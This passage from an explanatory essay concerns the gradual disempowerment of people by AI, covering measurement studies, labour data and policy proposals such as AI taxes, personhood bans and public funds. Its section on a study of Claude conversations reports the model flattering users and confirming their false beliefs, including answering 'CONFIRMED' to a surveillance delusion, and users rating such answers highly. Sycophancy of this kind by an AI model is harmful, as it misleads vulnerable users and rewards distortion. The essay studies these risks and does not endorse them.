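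Duvenaud is also working on a way to check forecasts of such open-ended changes. He and Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models, want to train a language model only on text from before, say, 1930, and see how much probability it assigns to real headlines from 1940. They could then use the method that worked best to forecast 2035 with a model trained on text up to 2025. Later text keeps getting into the old data, and the world may change faster in the future than it did in the past. But these tests could still show which kinds of prediction deserve any trust.

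### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude showed

The best data so far are about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, including Duvenaud, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

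One example is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't really believe that. Or she could keep her own view but ask the AI to write her public comment, and the comment could misrepresent her.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They counted a distortion as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or action based on a false belief. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe.

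| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Actual distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Actual distortion of actions | 0.018% |
| Actual distortion of value judgments | None found |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Distortion was more common among vulnerable users.

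In the worrying conversations, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed more often than it made things up, which was rare. For instance, it answered "CONFIRMED" to someone who thought that colleagues and intelligence agencies were following them. Other users asked for word-for-word messages to a partner, sent them, and regretted it, partly because they felt "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all the increase. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started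 leaving ratings.

Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also rated conversations favourably when they had actually adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted against their values, probably because they noticed and regretted it. A satisfaction survey would therefore tend to miss the people whose beliefs an AI had distorted most successfully. Training on ratings might make the problem worse. However, in a test on 360 invented prompts, a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering ones.

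The study covers only one company's chatbot, and the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether most users later acted on what they had heard. The AI ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but two people picking among four levels at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. The true rate of actual distortion is probably higher than the study found, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice ruined their relationship.

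The study's definition also leaves out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Under it, a prisoner who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values is not situationally disempowered, and neither is a citizen who sincerely casts a vote she knows no longer changes anything. Other indicators are therefore needed to measure whether institutions respond to people.

### Delegation at work

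In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. A researcher who chooses the question and lets Claude run the experiments may affect the results more than one who spends the week fixing code.

Evidence from programming suggests that people have mostly delegated the lower-level decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Expertise still gave people leverage, since Claude did more work per instruction for those with more of it.

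The boundary may be moving, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test comparing how well Claude and humans chose the next step at difficult points in research. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If researchers stop choosing the next steps, they could still set the overall goal but find it harder to notice when the work has drifted from it.

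Other companies show a similar shift towards supervision. EconoTimes describes an MIT report on more than 20 companies, in which workers supervised automated systems more and operated processes by hand less. The report found no consistent change in the skills they needed. Anthropic (2026) also tracks how much autonomy users give Claude, and Duvenaud would like more companies to publish such data. None of these figures shows whether supervisors can still change the direction of the work. To find out, a company would have to record how often supervisors tried to change it and whether it changed.

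### Displacement in call centres

Call centres provide some of the clearest data on job losses. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, although that doesn't prove chatbots caused it.

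The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding. The industry includes much more than call centres, so the two findings can both be true.

A 5.3% fall hurts the workers concerned. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who move on find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But these workers still have their votes, and other employers still need them. Displacement would support the disempowerment argument much more strongly if people were losing jobs across the economy, could not find other work, and governments had stopped responding to them.

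### Missing baselines, gamed measures and unknown thresholds

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a society serves its people. Statisticians have decades of figures on wages, but no comparable record of how much influence an ordinary citizen had in 1990. Ministers signed papers they hadn't read even before AI wrote any, so evaluators could plant errors in recommendations from human staff as well, to get a baseline. If officials catch 60% of those errors and 20% of the ones in recommendations that seem to come from AI, the difference is more informative than either rate alone. This comparison is possible only while human staff still write recommendations.

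Indicators also become less reliable when someone has a reason to improve them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a law required officials to overrule AI in at least 2% of cases, the housing official could comply by reversing the AI's decisions on four low-stakes applications a day. Duvenaud expects the measures people care about most to attract the most manipulation. For example, if a law guaranteed humans 10% of national income, combinations of human and AI might claim to count as human. Planted errors are harder to game, as long as neither the official nor the AI knows which cases are tests.

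The most serious gap is that nobody knows how much influence people can lose and still recover it. Suppose the housing office has 100 people who can decide applications without AI and needs 40 to keep running if the system fails. If 10% leave each year and nobody replaces them, 43 remain after eight years and 39 after nine. By then the office has too few people to run without AI and can't easily go back, even though its costs, approval rate and tenants' satisfaction haven't changed.

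The office could find this out by running without AI for one week a year. A country can't rehearse the loss of its economy or army, so it would have to estimate its threshold from many smaller tests. A low score on an index would be a reason to test whether people could still regain their influence, but not proof that they couldn't.

### What would count against the thesis

Rising incomes and good public services would be weak evidence that people are keeping their influence, because gradual disempowerment could begin while people have both. A useful test needs a case where people want one thing and the institutions around them would gain from another.

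Researchers could compare public agencies that have automated to different degrees and record how each responds when a court or an elected council orders it to reverse a profitable or convenient policy. If the most automated agencies obeyed as fully and quickly as the least automated, that would be good evidence against the claim that people lose influence as AI replaces them. The evidence would be stronger if the agencies also passed tests with planted errors and could run without AI.

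Political history could also count against the thesis. Jedlička points out that gradual scenarios usually assume that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. If voters in several countries repeatedly noticed a loss of influence, forced governments or companies to reverse it, and kept what they regained, steady decline would look much less likely. One successful protest wouldn't be enough, since the same change could return a few years later under another name.

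For culture, researchers could test Davidson's prediction, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that others will copy the people who visibly do well. Sharma and colleagues' study gives a slight reason to doubt this, since people gave high ratings to conversations that had misled them. But those ratings only record how people felt that day. The prediction is about what they and their neighbours do over years, so researchers would need to follow the same people long enough to see whom they imitate.

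Even good results would be only moderately reassuring for now, because every society researchers could study, including Norway, still needs its people. The strongest evidence against the thesis would come from a place that no longer did, such as a region whose mines, farms and data centres ran without local labour. If residents there still regularly won disputes with the owners over land and electricity, something besides their usefulness would be protecting them.

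## Laws and institutions that preserve human influence

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use countries that depend on oil and minerals to predict how governments and companies will treat people once AI can do their jobs. These countries are the closest current examples of places that don't need most of their residents' work. A government that sells oil has less to gain from good schools than one that taxes wages, because its income depends mainly on getting the oil to port.

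Drago and Laine call the same incentive in an AI economy the "intelligence curse", and they expect it to be stronger than in oil states. Oil runs out, so rulers have a reason to build up other industries, but AI keeps improving. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials that oil states still need.

Drago and Laine want governments to fund defences against AI-enabled catastrophes, partly because a catastrophe would give governments an excuse to centralise control of AI. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, so that more people have time to acquire a stake in the AI economy. They admit that such tools won't keep human labour valuable for ever. They also argue that countries should strengthen their democracies before people lose their bargaining power.

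Kulveit and colleagues distinguish measures that limit AI's influence from measures that strengthen people's influence. They expect limits to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have more reason to get around a limit the more it costs them, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind countries whose people have less say.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its public oil fund is worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit the democracy it had before the oil, its capable civil service and its working courts. They also cite research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states with fairly strong democracies avoided this.

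In Equatorial Guinea, resource income averaged a little over $8,000 per person a year from 1995 to 2014, but the president's circle kept most of it. Infant mortality fell slowly, from 263 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010. Oman was also an autocracy with about the same resource income, yet its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 to 9. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty.

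The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain Oman's generosity by the threat of revolt. The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than the term "resource curse" suggests. Resource income lets rulers neglect people, but they do so only if nobody can punish them for it, as Norwegian voters and Omani rebels could. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect AI to remove the threat of revolt, which leaves democracy as the main protection.

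One proposed warning sign is a rise in the share of state revenue that comes from company taxes, from its 2022 average of 11.5% in rich countries towards the levels of resource-dependent states. Norway would meet this criterion. The sign indicates that a government could ignore its people and still fund itself, so someone would still have to check whether voters and courts can stop it from doing so.

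### Requiring a human decision

The most direct limit on AI is a law that reserves certain decisions for people. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades countries on a five-step scale, from requiring no human oversight to requiring a person in every critical decision. In health insurance, an early test of such laws, California has required since January 2025 that a qualified health professional decide whether care is medically necessary. AI Law Wiki's *United States State Legislation* lists an Alabama law on AI in coverage decisions that the governor signed in April 2026.

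Suppose an insurer handles a million claims a year and pays its reviewers $100 an hour. The reviews cost about $16.7 million if reviewers spend ten minutes on each claim, and about $400,000 if they spend 15 seconds agreeing with the AI. Both practices could satisfy a law that requires only a human decision, but customers of the careful insurer would pay over $16 million more in premiums, and those who choose by price would leave.

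Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, gives a different reason to require human decisions: people lose the ability to govern if they stop doing it. He would have people deliberate on some important choices even when AI could decide better, despite the lost efficiency. In his simulations, milder safeguards such as a right to contest decisions delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These numbers depend on his assumptions about how quickly capacity fades, so they illustrate his argument but are weak evidence for it.

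To preserve staff skills without having people review every claim, the insurer could pick 5% of claims at random and have staff decide them without seeing the AI's answer. At ten minutes each, this would cost about $830,000, and it would also show how often people and the AI disagree. Patients whose claims were in the other 95% would still need a right to appeal to a person.

### Barring AI from owning property

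Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards and serving as senior executives, and they want the ban now, before companies have a reason to oppose it. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have already banned legal personhood for AI, meaning the ability to hold rights and duties, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Tennessee's bill passed this year, 26–6 in the Senate and 93–2 in the House (AI Law Wiki, *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). An Ohio bill goes further and would stop AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company.

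These laws have few drawbacks today because AI has no legal rights anyway. AI Frontiers expects them mainly to restrain judges who might otherwise have recognised such rights. They could cause problems later, if an agent causes harm that no court can trace to a negligent person. Some scholars would let advanced AI hold assets so that courts could fine it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a compromise in which human-owned companies, called A-corps, hold the agents' assets. In response to the worry about disempowerment, it argues that people could still vote and regulate AI. But part of that worry is that votes would lose their force, so this response assumes much of what is in dispute.

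A ban on ownership also leaves a large gap, because owners can lose control while keeping their title. The four laws don't address whether AI agents can run a company that people own on paper. Competition between states creates another gap. *Ohio House Bill 469*, an online discussion of the bill, raises the question of what would happen to a company from a state that allows AI officers. American courts usually decide questions about a company's management under the law of the state where it is registered, so a company might escape the ban by registering elsewhere.

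### Taxing AI

In one of Drago and Laine's examples, an AI system does an employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. If the employee costs $50,000, a 100% tax on the AI system raises its price to $20,000, and the company still saves $30,000 by switching. The tax would have to reach 400% to remove the saving. An ordinary tax therefore raises money without saving many jobs.

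Kulveit and colleagues would spend some of the tax revenue on keeping people employed in important sectors. The 100% tax raises $10,000 per AI worker, so the tax on three of them could fund the $30,000 subsidy needed to make one person as cheap to employ as an AI. The subsidies would do the most good where they kept people able to run a court or a power grid without AI, since a job that nobody needs gives its holder little power.

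*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways such taxes can fail. AI is hard to define, some companies will treat the tax as a fee for carrying on as before, and others may lobby for exemptions or move to places with lower taxes. Norway can tax oil profits at 78% because oil fields can't be moved, but an AI company can put its next data centre in another country. Governments could instead charge the tax where the customers are, as they do with sales taxes. Customers would then pay part of the tax through higher prices, and companies that ran open-weight models on their own computers might avoid the tax.

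*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, to be introduced before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. Acting early is sensible, but a later government could still repeal the tax or spend the money on itself.

### An income that is hard to take away

A universal income paid from these taxes would make people depend on the state at a time when it needed them less. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes pilot programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid participants roughly $1,300 a month for a year. A reporter who followed some of the participants thought small purchases had "made all the difference". The pilots show how money can improve people's lives, but they can't show whether recipients would have any power over whoever was paying. Payments on this scale to all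 340 million Americans would cost about $5.3 trillion a year.

A public fund would give the payments a more permanent source. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create one in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) explains that certain AI companies would have to transfer half their equity to a fund run by seven commissioners, who would also gain votes and seats on the companies' boards. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, from Sanders's office, this tax would also apply to shares issued later, which should stop companies from diluting the public's stake. The bill was still a proposal at the end of August, and the companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

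The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year for direct payments and for services such as health care, education and housing (*American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*). *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports an estimated value of $7 trillion and a first dividend of $1,000 per person. Those dividends alone would use nearly all of the $350 billion that a 5% payout would provide. To match the Bay Area payments, the fund would need to be about 15 times as large. It would also shrink if AI shares fell, perhaps in the same years that people most needed the money.

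American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. One plausible example is a government that owns half the shares and profits when the companies replace workers, but is also responsible for regulating them.

A government can cut a fund's dividend, as Alaska's did in 2016. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The governor vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, which reduced each payment to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needs the legislature's approval like other spending. Residents could still vote the governor out. The vote also protects Norwegians, who own no personal shares in their country's fund.

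Individually owned shares would be harder to take away. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* says that officials in the Trump administration discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for individual children. Under a similar proposal from Davidson, people would have to invest a grant and could spend only the income.

| Design | What a government must do to end the income | Main remaining weakness |
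|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment from taxes | Leave it out of the budget | People depend on each new government |
| Public fund with a dividend | Spend the dividend on something else | Officials control the shares |
| Constitutional right to a payment | Amend or ignore the constitution | Courts need someone to enforce their orders |
| Individually owned shares | Confiscate the property of millions of people | Owners may sell, and few will vote |

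If a government gives citizens shares in companies, there is a serious risk that they will sell them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group eventually acquired much of the country's industry. A better design would ban the sale of the shares, give new shares to each newborn, and spread the investments across many industries and countries. Investors would pay to set this up if the government took shares from companies, and taxpayers would pay if it bought them. Either way, a country that took too much at once might push new AI companies abroad.

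### Faster courts and laws people can check

A government with AI could cut 200,000 people's benefits in one afternoon, while a court might take a year to decide whether the cuts were legal. Drago and Laine worry that the executive could become the only part of government fast enough to matter. They want faster courts and legislatures, stronger anti-corruption laws and limits on political donations. Taxpayers would pay for the extra judges and staff. Competition threatens these reforms less than it threatens limits on companies, since quick and honest courts also attract business.

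*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends sunset clauses that automatically end the state's emergency uses of AI. These uses stop if the legislature does nothing, so even a slow legislature keeps some control.

AI could also tell politicians much more about what people want. Drago and Laine imagine a minister asking an AI detailed questions about voters' lives and getting answers as informative as a year of travelling among them. But the minister would have to trust whoever trained the AI to have made it describe voters honestly. Kulveit and colleagues add that making government more responsive doesn't necessarily protect people, since a direct democracy would follow public opinion even if AI had distorted it.

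Another proposal is to make AI systems or their outputs understandable enough for people to find their own way through law, science and public institutions. This can make decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI formula with 400 factors wrongly decides 3% of 100,000 applications for housing support, while six published rules wrongly decide 5%. The rules produce 5,000 errors, but if applicants can check them and get half the errors corrected, 2,500 remain. That is fewer than the 3,000 errors from a formula that nobody can check.

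### Forecasts and agreements

Kulveit and colleagues suggest conditional prediction markets, in which traders bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy. Suppose a contract pays $1 if workers receive more than half of national income in 2035. Trades in one market are refunded unless parliament passes an AI tax, and trades in a second are refunded unless parliament rejects it. If the contract costs 60 cents in the first market and 45 cents in the second, traders think workers are 15 percentage points more likely to receive that share with the tax. This doesn't prove that the tax would help workers, because parliament might be more likely to pass it when workers were already powerful.

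Tools for bargaining could help with competition itself. Drago and Laine describe AI that negotiates contracts among many parties, and AI auditors that check whether a company or country is keeping an agreement, without revealing its secrets. Such tools would make it easier for countries to adopt the same AI tax. But Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers before this technology and the institutions to use it are ready, so they don't want to rely on it.

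### Why Greenblatt ranks these measures low

Greenblatt supports redistribution and democracy but would rather work on AI representatives and mandatory interoperability. He also likes AI-assisted contracts and faster government but finds it hard to see how to advance them yet. He compares each measure's payoff with its difficulty and describes the results as quick guesses made in about an hour and a half.

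He has a stronger objection to Drago and Laine's plan to build tools that assist workers. Companies already have huge incentives to build these tools, so a few more people working on them would make little difference. The tools might also speed up AI progress, in which case people wouldn't stay useful longer than they otherwise would. He doubts that open or local models can compete with the big companies' models, and he thinks that forcing companies to release their most capable models would be very dangerous.

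Laine replied that culture and chance determine perhaps half the direction of the race to build AI agents, so people could still redirect some of it. Another commenter was sceptical, because full automation might be worth so much more than assistance that companies would pursue it anyway. Laine also argued that governments rarely adopt methods without a track record, so someone should start trying new ways of coordinating now.

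Greenblatt is probably right about tools for workers, since the market will produce them without help. His case for putting off redistribution and democratic reform is weaker. AI advisers may later design a better tax or voting system, but people would still have to adopt it, and by then they may have less power to do so.

### Who decides what culture is acceptable

Laws on income and voting don't prevent AI from changing what people want. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, June 2026) argues that people may not notice this influence because it also changes the standards they would judge it by. The paper therefore recommends that society act before new kinds of AI product reach the public.

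Permanent citizens' assemblies would make the main decisions. Members would be chosen by lot and serve in rotation, with guaranteed places for minorities. For AI companions, an assembly might decide whether emotional dependence or the loss of family support was the greater concern. Regulators would have to turn its decision into rules, although courts could still protect fundamental rights. Developers would have to show that any new class of cultural AI was culturally safe and get approval before releasing it. An international body would help countries recognise one another's rules, because AI-made culture crosses borders easily and strict countries might otherwise lose business to lax ones.

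Developers would pay for the approvals, and users would wait longer for products they might like. The greater danger is political. Kulveit and colleagues warn that states that decide what culture is acceptable would gain unprecedented power over how citizens understand the world. Britain had a similar approval rule for theatres, which needed a royal official's permission to stage new plays from 1737 to 1968. Parliament introduced the rule after playwrights mocked the prime minister, Robert Walpole.

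An assembly chosen by lot is harder to control than a single official, but someone still has to choose its advisers and decide which communities get guaranteed places. *Memetic Capture* acknowledges that organised interests could capture the assemblies and that official lists of a community's values could freeze a culture that was still changing. A community might also freely choose more AI influence, a problem for which the paper has no fully satisfactory answer.

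Some of its rules don't require anyone to judge culture. They would require AI companions to disclose that they are AI, and ban designs that exploit loneliness to keep people talking. These rules are safer to entrust to a government because they regulate how a product treats its users, not the opinions it expresses. Several states have started passing rules of this kind. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when a user could mistake the chatbot for a person. AI Law Wiki reports that Nebraska adopted a chatbot safety law in April, and that Tennessee has banned AI from presenting itself as a mental health professional.

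### What it would mean to align a whole society

All these measures assume some idea of a good result. Kulveit and colleagues use "ecosystem alignment" for research into how a society of people and AI systems can keep serving human interests. The user of one AI system can usually say whether it did what they wanted, but a society has no single user, its members disagree, and it influences what they want.

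Suppose AI runs a town's shops, news and council, and after ten years 90% of residents support closing the schools. The residents may have found a better way to teach children, or the news may have persuaded them that children no longer need to learn. An account of ecosystem alignment would have to explain how to distinguish these cases, how much weight to give the other 10%, and what the town must preserve in case people change their minds.

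Kulveit and colleagues expect useful ideas to come from ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems, but they offer no definition or test. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) still called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

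Some proposals address parts of the problem. *The Digital Gorilla* treats people, the state, companies and AI as four holders of power and examines how each can restrain the others. For example, citizens can refuse to use an AI system, the state can ban it, and its developer can limit its abilities. Sahoo instead proposes barriers between the economy, politics and culture, such as limits on companies' political speech, so that a failure in one is less likely to spread. These ideas partly conflict, because a barrier that stops companies from influencing politics may also make it harder for people to use politics to restrain companies. An account of ecosystem alignment would have to specify which connections to keep.

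Greenblatt would leave this problem to aligned AI advisers because it is hard and they could study it later. Laine doubts that AI trained to do well on measurable research tasks would do real work on such questions. The advisers would also need people to tell them whether an answer was acceptable, and those people would face the same difficulty as the town's residents.
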